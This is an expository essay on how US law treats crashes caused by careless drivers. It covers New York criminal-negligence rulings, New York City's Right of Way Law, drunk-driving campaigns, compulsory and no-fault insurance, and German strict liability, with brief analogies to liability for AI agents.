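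In *People v. Boutin* (1990), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled that "nonperception" of a risk, meaning a failure to notice it, is not enough to make a driver guilty of criminally negligent homicide, even if someone dies. On a dark, foggy night in November 1985, a truck driver on Interstate 87 hit a police car that had stopped in his lane, with its emergency lights flashing, behind a broken-down tractor trailer. The crash killed a state trooper and the driver of the tractor trailer, who was sitting in the police car. The driver of the truck that hit them and his passenger said they never saw the lights. A jury convicted the driver of the truck of criminally negligent homicide, but the Court of Appeals unanimously reversed the conviction. It held that a driver must have done something blameworthy that created or added to the risk of death, such as racing or ignoring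 a traffic signal.

Kazis objects that the legislature defined the crime by what the driver failed to perceive, and that the court added a requirement about what the driver did. The Oregon Supreme Court refused to follow *Boutin* for much the same reason, though courts in New Hampshire and Texas have adopted *Boutin*'s reasoning. The outcome is easier to defend than the reasoning, because five witnesses who had passed the police car that night thought it was on the shoulder, so an attentive driver could have misjudged the danger too. The jury also told the judge three times that it could not agree.

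The driver in *People v Cabrera* (New York Court of Appeals, 2008) had done more to create the danger. Brett Cabrera, who was 17 and sober, was driving four other teenagers. His junior license allowed him only two passengers that young and required him to make sure they wore seat belts, but none of them did. He entered a downhill curve at 70 to 72 miles an hour, where the speed limit was 55 and a sign recommended 40. Three of his passengers died. A jury convicted him, and the judge imposed the maximum sentence of one and a third to four years, which he served in a maximum security prison.

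The Court of Appeals threw out Cabrera's homicide convictions by four votes to three. The majority agreed that his speed was negligent and even blameworthy, but held that criminal negligence also requires a *morally* blameworthy element, such as deliberately accelerating towards an obvious danger. It contrasted him with speeding drivers who were also drunk, racing or running red lights. The majority did not think that a 17-year-old's bad misjudgment of a curve deserved such serious condemnation.

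The judges disagreed about the facts as well as the law. Judge Victoria Graffeo, dissenting, pointed out that Cabrera had partly crossed the double yellow line before the curve and had not braked. She thought jurors could reasonably conclude that he was trying to flatten out the curve like a racing driver, which would have been blameworthy even under the majority's test. *Cabrera* therefore left judges a lot of room to decide which kinds of speeding are immoral, and Kazis thinks the legislature should decide that instead. He also reports that some prosecutors now believe they must prove a driver knew the driving was dangerous, which is close to the test for recklessness, a more serious kind of fault.

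Juries convicted both Boutin and Cabrera, but appeal judges reversed the convictions. So reluctant jurors do not explain New York's rule, whatever English juries did in the 1950s.

Courts still apply this rule. In *People v Munise* (2023), prosecutors argued that a driver had failed to brake for 10 to 18 seconds, and a New York court held that this was not criminal negligence without something more. But the rule has limits. New York Appellate Digest's *Defendant Was Driving at More Than Twice the Posted Speed Limit* (2026) describes an August 2026 decision about a defendant who hit another car in a residential neighborhood and killed its driver. A divided appeals court reinstated a charge of criminally negligent homicide that the trial judge had dismissed, because of the defendant's speed combined with other factors, including the character of the neighborhood.

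In the imagined case, Ana was driving at 40 in a 30 zone and glanced down at her radio before she hit Ben. If Ben had died, a New York prosecutor would probably have had no homicide case, because her speeding was modest and she simply failed to see him. But an English prosecutor could have charged her with causing death by careless driving, even though Ben also made a mistake, because prosecutors there need to show only that the driving was more than a negligible cause of the death.

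*Boutin* would also protect many people who build AI agents, if courts applied its reasoning to them. An engineer who failed to foresee how an agent would go wrong would be in much the same position as the truck driver. An engineer who ignored a colleague's warning would be closer to the defendant in *People v. Paul V.S.*, which the court decided the same day. That defendant drove 90 mph in a 55 mph zone, sped up after his passenger told him to slow down, and killed a state trooper who was trying to stop him. The court upheld his conviction.

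### When the victim also made a mistake

Criminal law does not accept a victim's carelessness as a defense. Kazis argues that the New York police still treated it as one when they decided which drivers to pursue. In 2011 a truck driver, Leonardo Degianni, turned into the path of a cyclist, Mathieu Lefevre, killed him and left the scene. The police noted in their report that Degianni had not signaled, but also that Lefevre "should not have been passing on the right side". They closed the case because both men had made errors.

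This resembles the old civil rule of contributory negligence. Most civil courts had by then replaced that rule with comparative negligence, so the police probably treated Lefevre more harshly than a civil court would have. In other cases the police blamed victims who had done nothing wrong. For example, they held three-year-old Allison Liao responsible for her own death because, they said, she had broken free from her grandmother.

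Kazis relies on a few notorious cases, many of which he learned of through the campaigning news site Streetsblog, so his evidence cannot show how often this happened. But Brooklyn's district attorney at the time, Kenneth Thompson, also said that victims often got the blame without a full investigation. A victim's behavior can be relevant, because a driver who hits a pedestrian where no careful driver would have expected one may not have been negligent. That reasoning did not apply in Lefevre's case, because the police had found that the driver was at fault too.

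### New York City's Right of Way Law

In 2014 the New York City Council tried to get around the high standard for homicide. Under its Right of Way Law, a driver who fails to yield to a pedestrian or cyclist and injures or kills them commits a misdemeanor and can get up to 30 days in jail. Prosecutors only have to show that the driver failed to use due care, the ordinary civil standard of negligence, rather than gross carelessness or moral blame. Some campaigners who helped draft the law also wanted to make drivers prove that they had been careful, but the city backed away from this in a settlement with the bus drivers' union.

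The union had reason to worry, because police had made only 22 arrests under the law by March 2015, and six were of bus drivers. One council member, a former bus driver, complained that the law treated drivers as criminals "when such accidents occur". Kazis points out that the council member was assuming an accident cannot be a crime.

Few other drivers faced much risk of being charged. Streetsblog NYC's *NYPD Isn't Enforcing Mayor de Blasio's Key Vision Zero Law* (2015) reported that drivers in the city injured 11,109 pedestrians and killed 140 between September 2014 and September 2015. An earlier city study had found that failure to yield was the main factor in 27% of serious pedestrian injuries and deaths. If that share held for all injuries, about 3,000 of that year's cases involved a failure to yield, while police were bringing two or three charges a month.

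Most of the growth that followed was in civil penalties. According to Streetsblog NYC's *NYPD Ticketing More Drivers for Harming People With the Right of Way* (2017), police issued 1,920 civil summonses in 2016 but had filed misdemeanor charges against only 74 drivers since the law began. A civil summons carries a fine of up to $250, which many drivers do not pay. City Limits, a local news site, found that hearing officers dismissed 56% of the summonses issued in 2019. Police officers did not have to attend the hearings, and victims were usually not told about them, so the driver was often the only witness. One driver had struck a man carrying his one-year-old daughter across the street. The hearing officer dismissed that summons because the police officer had not written the maximum penalty on the form. The city said the 56% dismissal rate was similar to the rate for other kinds of summons.

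Arrests did rise, from 28 in 2017 to 49 in 2019. Meanwhile, drivers challenged the law in court. A judge ruled against it in 2016, but the city said the ruling was not binding and kept bringing charges (Meyer, 2016, *Advocates Don't Expect Judge's Ruling Against Right of Way Law to Hold*). The question reached the state's highest court in *People v Torres* (New York Court of Appeals, 2021). Carlos Torres had turned his truck into a crosswalk and killed a pedestrian who had the walk signal. A bus driver, Dave Lewis, had run over and killed a cyclist. Both men argued that ordinary negligence was too low a standard for a crime. The court disagreed and upheld their convictions, noting that New York already had a few crimes based on ordinary negligence and some that required no fault at all. Judge Rowan Wilson agreed with the result but called such laws "exceedingly rare". He also doubted that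 state law allowed the city to turn a traffic violation into a crime, a point neither driver had raised.

A sober driver who is merely careless can commit a crime in New York City, but the penalty is low and, at least until 2019, police seldom made an arrest. Changing the legal standard did little on its own, because officers still had to investigate crashes and bring charges.

### Sentences

American figures on charging are patchy, and the local counts given earlier are among the best available. Sentencing figures cover only the minority of drivers who are convicted.

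In *The Determinants of Punishment* (2000), the economists Glaeser and Sacerdote used vehicular homicide to test why courts punish people as they do. Drivers who kill someone have usually not chosen the victim, so who died should not affect the sentence if courts aim only to deter crime and keep dangerous people off the streets. But in a national sample, drivers who killed women got sentences 56% longer, and drivers who killed Black people got sentences 53% shorter. Glaeser and Sacerdote conclude that judges and juries are partly satisfying a taste for vengeance, which is stronger for some victims than for others.

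Their result for women is more reliable than their result for race. When they repeated the test with Alabama records, they again found longer sentences for killing women but no statistically detectable effect of race. Victims are also not quite random, since drivers often kill their own passengers, as Cabrera did. NBER's *Sentencing Homicides US*, a summary of the study, says that vehicular homicides typically involve substance abuse and reckless driving, so these are not mainly cases of sober inattention.

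### Necessity, luck and campaigns

Kazis offers three hypotheses for why people see crashes as a matter for civil law, and thinks some combination of them is probably right.

One reason sober drivers who kill are seldom charged with homicide is that driving seems necessary. Shill notes that the US Supreme Court has called it a "virtual necessity". If crashes are an unavoidable result of something everyone needs, it makes more sense to divide the losses than to forbid the conduct.

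Another reason is luck. Many drivers speed past a playground and arrive home safely, while one driver does the same and kills a child. Most drivers, including legislators, police officers and judges, have had close calls, and they do not like to think that they nearly committed a crime.

Kazis also points to organized campaigns. The American Automobile Association and its allies promoted the idea of jaywalking in the 1920s, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) later turned people against drunk drivers. If campaigns like these decide which crashes count as crimes, the line between crime and accident could have been different and could still change.

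Drunk driving is a good test of the three, because Americans came to judge it much more harshly after 1980 while depending on cars as much as ever. Candy Lightner founded MADD in California that year, after a drunk driver with earlier convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter. Its members told their stories to reporters and legislators, and sat in courtrooms to see how judges sentenced drunk drivers. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and every state complied. In 2000 Congress used the same threat to get states to set the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08%. Many states also began to suspend drivers' licenses after a failed breath test, without waiting for a conviction.

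Deaths fell a long way. By NHTSA's estimates, about 21,000 people died in 1982 in crashes that involved a driver over 0.08%, which was nearly half of all road deaths. By 2014 the figure was about 10,000. Deaths in all other crashes were about 23,000 in both years, although Americans drove almost twice as far in 2014. Better cars, seat belts and hospitals should have helped the victims of drunk and sober drivers about equally. So if nothing about drunk driving itself had changed, it would probably still have killed about 21,000 people in 2014. The difference is about 11,000 lives a year. (Some of this progress has since been lost, with about 12,400 drunk-driving deaths in 2023.)

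It is hard to say how much of this fall the new laws caused. The population was getting older and Americans were drinking less per head, which would have reduced drunk driving anyway. NHTSA credited the higher drinking age with saving 538 lives in 2017, about a twentieth of the difference. Economists disagree about the effect of the 0.08% limit. Thomas Dee estimated in 2001 that it cut traffic deaths by about 7%, while Donald Freeman found no effect in 2007. These estimates leave much of the fall unexplained. Changed attitudes probably account for some of it, and Kazis cites a 2006 review by James Fell and Robert Voas that credits MADD with changing attitudes and behavior. But laws and attitudes changed together and reinforced each other, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

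The drunk-driving campaign best fits Kazis's point about campaigns. Public tolerance of drunk driving fell after 1980, even though chance still decided which drunk drivers killed someone and people needed cars just as much as before. The need for cars still helps explain why the campaign succeeded against drunk drivers in particular. People can stop driving drunk without giving up driving, so MADD could condemn drunk drivers without threatening everyone else. MADD could also point to a legal alcohol limit that a breath test can check, whereas no instrument measures whether a driver paid enough attention.

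Drunk-driving laws also deal sensibly with the problem of luck. Police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone, so the basic offence depends on the risk the driver took rather than on who happened to be in the road. An equivalent for AI agents would be a penalty for releasing one without a required safeguard, whether or not the agent caused harm.

But necessity cannot fully explain the leniency towards sober drivers. Nobody needs to take a curve marked 40 miles an hour at 70, yet New York's highest court did not consider this a crime. Britain also depends on cars, yet it began convicting many more careless sober drivers after RoadPeace's campaign.

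### The case against heavier punishment

This does not mean that American prosecutors should charge many more sober drivers with homicide. The threat of prison deters people who think about it, and the truck driver in *Boutin* had not noticed any risk that would make him do so. Most drivers also already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, since they could die in one. But the New York court has suggested that the legislature made negligent killing a crime partly to encourage people to pay attention. Prosecution could plausibly discourage habits such as reading messages at the wheel, but it is much less likely to prevent a single mistake in fog.

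The evidence on deterrence is mixed. *Punishment and Deterrence* (Hansen, 2015) compared drivers in Washington State whose breath tests were just above and just below the legal limits. Those just above 0.08%, who faced penalties, were up to 2 percentage points less likely to reoffend, a relative fall of 17%. But inattention, unlike driving home after several drinks, is usually not a choice that people can plan around. Works in Progress' *How the War on Drunk Driving Was Won* reports sceptics' view that people who commit crimes mostly follow what their community accepts rather than calculating the penalty.

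The record for sober driving is even harder to interpret. Fatal collisions in Britain fell by 42% over the decade in which convictions became more common, but they could have fallen for many other reasons. In New York City, traffic deaths did not rise in any year from 2014 to 2018, but police were then making at most a few dozen arrests a year under the Right of Way Law, probably too few to have made much difference.

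Heavier punishment would also fall unevenly. The sentencing gaps that Glaeser and Sacerdote found suggest this, and so does the way police enforce traffic law. Streetsblog NYC's *Stop — in the name of ... wha?* (2025) reported that cyclists, including e-bike riders, make under 2% of trips on New York's streets and cause a similarly small share of pedestrian injuries. Yet they received 15% of the tickets that police officers wrote for running red lights in the first nine months of 2024. Some of this gap could be fair, because cyclists may run more red lights than drivers, but a cyclist who runs one does much less damage. In spring 2025 the police commissioner ordered a crackdown in which cyclists got criminal summonses instead of traffic tickets. Criminal summonses to cyclists rose tenfold in one quarter, according to Gothamist's *NYC cyclists see tenfold increase in criminal summonses under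 NYPD push* (2025). Police who get broader powers to punish dangerous road behavior may not use them against the people who cause the most harm.

In 1962, Ronald Bell, a Conservative member of the British Parliament, proposed abolishing the offence of causing death by dangerous driving. He thought civilized law should punish people for what they did, not for consequences that depended on chance, and he pointed out that the driving was no worse than in an ordinary case of dangerous driving. A driver who knocked down a healthy young person who recovered would almost always get a fine, but if the victim was old and frail and died, the driver could go to prison for up to five years.

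Marples replied that ordinary people would be outraged if courts ignored the consequences. He asked whether firing a revolver and killing six people was no worse than missing them and hitting the lights. This was a poor comparison because, unlike most bad drivers, a man who fires at a crowd means to do harm. His better example was manslaughter, which carried a heavier maximum sentence than unlawful wounding even though chance may decide whether a wound is fatal. The driving offence was therefore consistent with the rest of the law, whether or not that law was fair. Bell withdrew his proposal.

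Someone could accept much of Bell's argument and still think that New York is too lenient. Bell wanted courts to punish dangerous driving according to how dangerous it was, and one of his supporters, Niall MacDermot, was willing to raise the penalty for dangerous driving that killed nobody. Driving bans fit this approach better than prison because they remove the danger and judges may be more willing to impose them. The Spectator (1959) predicted that courts would be reluctant to convict motorists as long as they had to send them to the same jails as burglars and forgers, and suggested special penalties instead. But courts can be reluctant to impose bans too. The minimum ban for causing death by careless driving is a year, and in 2015 up to 21% of the drivers sentenced for it in England and Wales did not get one.

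## Compulsory insurance since 1927: how insurers came to pay without settling who was at fault

Most careless drivers never face a criminal charge, so a claim for money is usually the only legal remedy their victims have. The law requires the victim to prove that the driver was negligent, but American insurers have paid most serious claims since at least the 1930s, often without anyone establishing who was at fault.

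### Why drivers are liable only for negligence

American judges chose negligence as the general rule before there were cars. Most scholars think that in the eighteenth century, people who injured someone had to pay whether or not they had been careless. Gifford (*Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, 2018) argues that railroads changed this. Locomotives caused far worse injuries than horses and carts, so strict liability would have exposed the railroads to enormous claims. Judges thought railroads were useful, so they did not want to frighten off investors. Other historians give more weight to political ideas. Nineteenth-century liberals saw an order to pay damages as a limit on the defendant's freedom, which was hard to justify if the defendant had done nothing wrong.

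Courts kept strict liability for a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. Driving kills many more people than blasting, but it does not qualify because almost everyone drives. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care and is not in common use.

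A reasonable argument for this exception is that drivers expose one another to about the same risk, so strict liability would mostly move money among people who are equally likely to be on either side of a claim. But this does not apply to pedestrians, who pose almost no danger to drivers. Under the common-use test, a dangerous activity can also become exempt from strict liability by becoming popular. Germany and several other countries chose differently.

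### Massachusetts and Connecticut in 1927

A right to damages is worth little if the driver has no money. In the early nineteenth century, lawyers considered insurance against one's own negligence almost immoral because it might encourage carelessness. Companies began selling liability insurance in the United States in the 1880s, and judges came to see buying it as responsible because it ensured that a business could pay what it owed (Abraham 2005, *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*).

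Insurance also brought more claims, because people seldom sue someone who can't pay. *The Chicken and the Egg* (Scales 2008), a review of a later book by Abraham, gives an example from Boston. In 1880 only a dozen people sued over negligently driven horse carriages, while in 1900 there were 1,400 claims against the city's new electric streetcars. Streetcars were heavier and faster, so some of the increase must reflect additional injuries, but a streetcar company, unlike most carriage drivers, also had money to pay claims.

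In 1929, only 27% of registered cars had liability insurance. Two states had already tried to address the lack of coverage with laws that took effect in January 1927.

Massachusetts required every car owner to have liability insurance before driving, with cover of at least $5,000 for injury to one person. Connecticut passed a *financial responsibility law*. Laws of this kind generally let motorists drive uninsured until their first crash. After that, they had to prove they could pay for any future damage, usually by buying a policy, or risk losing the right to drive. The victim of the first crash could still get nothing.

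Other states preferred Connecticut's approach, and 29 jurisdictions had financial responsibility laws by 1935. Insurers had lobbied against compulsory insurance because they feared having to cover bad drivers at a loss, and Scales reports that they did have to. Compulsory insurance spread mainly after 1970, with 22 states requiring it by 1975 and 45 by 1997. Today New Hampshire is the only state without it.

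The purpose of car insurance changed too. The earliest policies protected wealthy owners from losing their assets. By 1937 the highest court in Massachusetts had held that the compulsory law was meant "to provide compensation to persons injured through the operation of the automobile", not only to protect the owner. In *Two Roads Diverge for Civil Recourse Theory*, Robinette (2013) treats this change as the start of a system that pays victims with little regard to fault.

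If the purpose of compulsory insurance is to pay victims, the required amounts have moved in the wrong direction. The Massachusetts minimum was $5,000 in 1927, which is more than $90,000 in today's money. It is now $25,000, so the guaranteed protection has lost almost three-quarters of its value.

### The Columbia study of 1932

In 1932 a committee of academics, lawyers and social scientists at Columbia University published the first large study of who got paid after car crashes. For temporary disabilities, it examined about 2,500 closed cases with insured drivers and 900 with uninsured drivers. For permanent disabilities, it had only 192 insured cases and 90 uninsured ones. Robinette reports the results for disabilities, and Gifford reports those for deaths.

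| Outcome for the victim | Driver insured | Driver uninsured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary disability: received some money | 86% | 27% |
| Permanent disability: received some money | 96% | 21% |
| Death: payment covered medical and funeral costs | 77% | 7% |

Part of this gap probably reflects wealth, since drivers who bought insurance were likely to be richer and more of them could have paid anyway. But wealth can't explain why 96% of people permanently disabled in crashes with insured drivers received money. Victims should have received nothing if the driver had been careful or, under contributory negligence, if they had been even slightly careless themselves. Such cases very likely made up more than 4% of the total. The committee wrote that "the principle of liability without fault seems almost to be recognized".

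The study is less informative about how much victims received. A token payment counts as "some money", and nearly a quarter of the families bereaved by insured drivers got too little to cover the medical and funeral bills.

The committee proposed that every car owner should carry insurance that paid limited benefits regardless of fault, as employers already did for injuries at work. No American state adopted the plan, and reformers turned to other issues after the Second World War began. Saskatchewan, in Canada, introduced a no-fault scheme in 1946.

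### How an adjuster settles a claim

An *adjuster* is the insurance employee who decides what to offer a claimant. The classic account of the job is *Settled Out of Court* (1970) by the sociologist H. Laurence Ross, which Robinette summarizes at length. Ross interviewed 67 adjusters and supervisors at three companies, followed adjusters on their rounds for about 30 days, and analyzed 2,216 injury claims that one insurer closed in two months of 1962.

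Suppose two cars collide at a junction. One driver, Dana, has $4,000 in medical bills and claims against the other. Both drivers insist their light was green, and there are no witnesses.

The other driver tells his insurer about the crash and then has little more to do with the claim. His policy gives the insurer control of the defense and any settlement. In a 1964 Michigan study, a third of the defendants questioned did not know whether the person claiming against them had received any money.

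The adjuster then sorts the case into a familiar type, such as a rear-end collision or a red-light case. Under negligence law, fault depends on what a reasonable driver would have done in the circumstances. Ross found that adjusters asked only whether a driver had broken a traffic rule, not whether the driver meant to break it, knew about it, or had a good reason. In Dana's case, the adjuster can't tell who broke the rule, and after a short investigation puts her chance of winning in court at 40%.

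Next the adjuster values the injury. For routine claims, adjusters multiplied the medical bills, often by three, instead of asking how much pain the claimant had suffered. At three times her medical bills, Dana's claim is worth $12,000 if she wins.

The offer depends on what a trial would cost. If the insurer would spend $5,000 defending the case, a trial would cost it 0.4 × $12,000 + $5,000 = $9,800 on average, so it saves money by settling for anything less. If Dana would spend $3,000 on the trial, she can expect to net 0.4 × $12,000 − $3,000 = $1,800, so she gains from any higher offer. Adjusters were reluctant to pay less than the medical bills, even when they seriously doubted that their driver was at fault, so Dana might settle for $5,000.

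The insurer can settle with Dana for $5,000 without deciding who was at fault. Under contributory negligence, which applied in almost every state when Ross did his research, the other driver owed Dana $12,000 if he ran the light and nothing if she did. A $5,000 payment is wrong in either case, but it is roughly right on average over many such claims. The insurer cares about the average because it has thousands of claims. Dana has only one, but she may still prefer a certain $5,000 to a chance at $12,000.

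Adjusters also had personal reasons to settle. Their supervisors pressed them to close cases quickly, and they soon learned that "claims are extinguished most easily by paying them". Ross found that adjusters seldom refused a claim outright unless the loss was trivial.

Fault still affected how much insurers paid. Ross stressed that payments broadly followed the insurers' view of liability and damages, and insurers offered less when they had stronger doubts about liability. Adjusters also examined large claims more closely than small ones.

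Lawyers for the injured adapted to this system. From the late 1940s they shared information about settlements and verdicts through a national association, and some began to settle claims with insurers in batches. More recently, Engstrom has studied "settlement mills", firms that advertise heavily, accept almost every client and hardly ever go to court. An employee of one told her that the firm investigated only whether someone had insurance. The mills for which she could calculate a rate took between 0.2% and 0.5% of their cases to trial, compared with about 2.8% for car crash victims with conventional lawyers. She had information on only a dozen firms, so the share of claims that settlement mills handle is unclear.

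Settling claims this way avoids a slow, expensive full inquiry into every damaged fender. Between October 1928 and April 1930, car crashes made up 30% of new cases in New York County's main trial court. But John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, who believe that tort law exists to redress wrongs, worry about what victims and the public lose. Many claimants want someone to take their complaint seriously as well as pay them, and other drivers do not learn what the law requires from private settlements. Safety also suffers. If the signals at Dana's junction were faulty and both lights really were green, a quick settlement would probably not reveal it.

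### The no-fault laws and why they lost support

In 1965 two law professors, Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell, published a plan to stop asking about fault in smaller cases. In the schemes that states based on it, every car owner bought insurance that paid the medical bills and lost wages of the people in the car and any pedestrian the car hit, up to a modest limit. The insurance paid nothing for pain and suffering, but people with serious injuries could still sue. Dana would have claimed her $4,000 and her lost wages from her own insurer without needing to argue about the light.

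Critics of the existing system had strong evidence that it was wasteful and arbitrary. The 1964 Michigan study found that only 37% of crash victims received anything through a tort claim, and 23% received no compensation from any source. By Scales's account, less than half of every dollar spent on car liability claims reaches victims, compared with 68 cents under workers' compensation after states adopted it. *No-Fault Drives Again* (Hager, 1998) cites a 1978 Senate report which estimated that victims with losses under $500 received four and a half times what they had lost, while those with losses over $25,000 received about a third.

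Opponents of no-fault objected that it takes away victims' right to claim from the person who hurt them and makes them buy their own protection instead. They also thought drivers would be less careful if they had less reason to fear a lawsuit.

Massachusetts became the first state with a no-fault law in 1971. By 1976, more than two dozen states had some version, though many of these added no-fault benefits without restricting the right to sue. No state has joined them since, and several, including Nevada, Georgia and Connecticut, have repealed their laws. Engstrom's *An Alternative Explanation for No-Fault's Demise* (2012) describes how no-fault went from being called "inevitable" to being considered dead within a decade.

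The main reason was cost. Supporters had promised cheaper insurance, but RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (2010) found that premiums rose faster in no-fault states than elsewhere, mostly because of medical bills. Gifford's summary of the RAND research explains part of the increase. In some states, victims could sue for pain and suffering once their medical bills passed a set amount, and extra treatment, which no-fault insurance covered, helped them reach it. No-fault insurers also usually paid before health insurers did, and victims in no-fault states used chiropractors and physical therapists more.

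Scales also blames legislators for weakening the schemes so much that they were bound to fail, and notes that the schemes, with their low benefit limits, still overpaid small injuries and underpaid large ones. Engstrom (2015), in *Exit, Adversarialism, and the Stubborn Persistence of Tort*, found that no-fault schemes of various kinds kept losing cases to the courts and became slower and more combative as lawyers got involved.

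Most American states therefore never tested a pure no-fault system, so their experience can't show that one would fail. It does show that a scheme that pays medical bills regardless of fault needs another way to control those bills. Insurers in states without no-fault laws were already settling routine claims much as a no-fault scheme would, so the two groups of states differed less in practice than in law.

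### What an insurer pays after a death

Compulsory insurance works worst when someone dies. Suppose Ana and Ben's crash happened in California and killed Ben, and a jury put his family's loss at $3 million and assigned him a fifth of the fault. Ana would owe his family $2.4 million. She has no savings and only the state's minimum insurance, which covers $30,000 for one person's injury or death, up from $15,000 before January 2025.

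| Who bears the loss | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Ana's insurer | $30,000 |
| Ana | $0, plus higher premiums |
| Ben's family | $2,970,000 |

The insurer would probably offer the $30,000 quickly, because a court could make it pay the whole $2.4 million if it unreasonably refused to settle within the limit. In return for the money, it would ask the family to give up all claims against Ana. The family could refuse, sue her and try to collect from her future wages. But she could file for bankruptcy, which usually wipes out debts from ordinary negligence (though not from drunk driving). Their lawyer would therefore probably advise them to accept, and might keep a third as a fee, leaving them $20,000. They might also have life insurance, or their own cover against drivers with too little insurance, if Ben or someone in the family had bought it.

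Fault matters even less here than in Dana's case. California reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault, even when the victim is mostly to blame. Ana would owe at least $30,000 even if she bore only 1% of the blame, so the insurer would pay the family the same amount if her share were higher. In most other states, a victim who bears more than half the fault gets nothing, so a dispute over fault could still matter there.

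Ana's premium would go up, but not in proportion to the harm. California insurers must give drivers with good records a discount of at least 20%, and a driver who is mainly at fault in a crash that injures or kills someone loses it for three years. Ana would have lost the same discount for breaking Ben's wrist. If she had been paying $800 a year with the discount, she would now pay at least $1,000, which adds at least $600 over three years. Her insurer could also raise the price further or decline to renew the policy.

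The California minimum is not unusually low for an American state, but other rich countries require much more. The European Union's minimum is €1.3 million for each victim, or about $1.5 million, according to the blog Politics of Cars. With that much cover, Ana's insurer would have paid well over half of what she owed. Politics of Cars argues that American drivers should have to carry eight-figure cover, based on the Department of Transportation's current value of $13.7 million for a life saved. This would make driving unaffordable for some people, and others would probably drive without insurance. But even a much lower minimum would be a large improvement on $30,000.

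Victims have still gained a lot from insurance. In 1932 a permanently disabled person was more than four times as likely to receive money if the driver had insurance. Compulsory laws later led more drivers to carry it. Because insurers routinely settle, people with modest injuries can usually get their medical bills paid without a trial, even when they can't prove who was at fault. People with the worst injuries, and the families of those killed, have gained much less.

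### Whether insurance makes drivers less careful

Economists have long suspected that moral hazard causes some crashes. The best-known evidence is Cohen and Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003), which covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998.

Cohen and Dehejia studied the changes in insurance that followed new compulsory insurance laws. They argued that states did not pass these laws in response to sudden changes in road deaths. Simply comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would not have isolated the effect of insurance on deaths, because a high death rate may also persuade people to buy insurance. Their approach, called an *instrumental variable* method, works only if the laws affected deaths solely by getting more people to buy insurance.

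Compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each percentage-point drop in that share increased road deaths by about 2%, and that no-fault limits on lawsuits increased them by about 6%.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of these effects. If both figures for compulsory insurance are right, the laws should have raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured this directly, they found a slight decrease that was not statistically significant. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law, but they could not observe those drivers separately. When they looked only at the four-year window around each new law, neither the effect of insurance on deaths nor the effect of no-fault remained significant, though they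 point out that this left them with much less data.

The 2% figure is also hard to believe. If newly insured drivers had been about as dangerous as everyone else before they bought insurance, 1% of drivers would have caused about 1% of deaths. For total deaths to rise by 2%, those drivers would have to become three times as deadly. Even if they started out three times as dangerous as average, they would have to become two-thirds more dangerous. Some might drive more once insured, but probably not that much more.

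Other research is mixed. Cohen and Dehejia discuss four earlier American studies of no-fault. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that it increased deaths, and a team led by David Cummins found the same in 2001. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reran Landes's analysis with more years of data and got the opposite result, while Paul Kochanowski and Madelyn Young found no significant effect. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates in states that had raised their insurance minimums. That is a reason for caution about raising them, although those states may differ from others in ways that also affect deaths.

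Hager explains well why the effect might be small. Drivers already have strong reasons to avoid a crash, because they could die, kill someone they love, or lose their license. Fear of a lawsuit probably matters much less. Judgment-proof drivers like Ana had little to fear from a lawsuit anyway, and a premium at least makes them pay something towards the risk they create.

Insurance probably makes some drivers slightly less careful, but the effect is probably much smaller than Cohen and Dehejia estimate. They argue that insurance may make victims more likely to be paid but also make people more likely to be hurt, and they say their data can't show which matters more.

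### Whether insurers make driving safer

Insurers could also reduce crashes by charging dangerous drivers more. Abraham notes that judges recognized this possibility in the late nineteenth century, but for decades reformers cared more about paying victims than about preventing injuries.

Hager doubts that car insurance premiums work well as an incentive to drive carefully. Insurers set prices partly by drivers' past crashes and traffic tickets, but most careless acts lead to neither. A driver can run red lights for years without a crash, while a careful driver can have two in a year through bad luck. Within the normal range of driving habits, he argues, the number of crashes a person has depends more on where they drive than on how well. He found even less evidence that premiums change how people drive.

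He was writing in 1998, when insurers could not cheaply observe how people drove. Many insurers now offer discounts to customers who let them record their driving, which answers part of his objection. A driver who pays more for speeding this month has a much clearer reason to slow down than one who might pay more after a crash. But these programs are voluntary and probably attract people who already drive carefully.

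Insurers contribute more clearly to safety through research. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests new cars and publishes the results, so buyers can compare models and carmakers have a commercial reason to do well. These tests can prevent injuries without anyone first deciding which driver was at fault.

However, low policy limits weaken insurers' interest in safety. Ana's insurer loses $30,000 whether she kills Ben or shatters his leg, so it saves nothing if he is injured instead of killed. With European limits, it would have far more reason to find out which drivers and vehicles are likely to kill people. A company that insured AI agents would also have less reason to prevent the worst losses if its policies paid only a small part of them.

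## Germany, France, New Zealand and Sweden: rules that do not wait for a driver's fault

American courts exempt driving from strict liability partly because almost everyone drives. Most adults in Germany, France and New Zealand drive too, yet an injured pedestrian there can get compensation without proving that the driver was careless. So the United States could have had mass car ownership without the negligence rule. The Columbia committee proposed an alternative in 1932, but no state adopted it.

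### The same collision in five countries

In the original example, Ana was speeding and looking at her radio. The rules differ most when the driver does nothing wrong, so suppose instead that she keeps to the speed limit and watches the road. Ben steps out from between two parked cars, too close for her to stop, and again loses $200,000 in medical bills and wages. An American court would award him nothing, because Ana was not negligent.

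Germany's first road traffic act dates from May 1909, according to Magnus (2019). Under section 7 of the current *Road Traffic Act*, the vehicle's keeper (usually its owner) must compensate anyone the vehicle injures while it is in operation. The only general defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a landslide. A pedestrian stepping into the road does not qualify, so Ana would be liable.

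Ben's own carelessness would still reduce his claim, and a German court could cut it to nothing if he had been reckless enough. Young children get more protection. A 2002 reform exempted them from liability for accidents in motor traffic. A 2004 ruling listed in the University of Texas' *Tort Law* limited the exemption to situations that are difficult for a child because of the particular dangers of traffic. A child who chases a ball into the road is a clear example.

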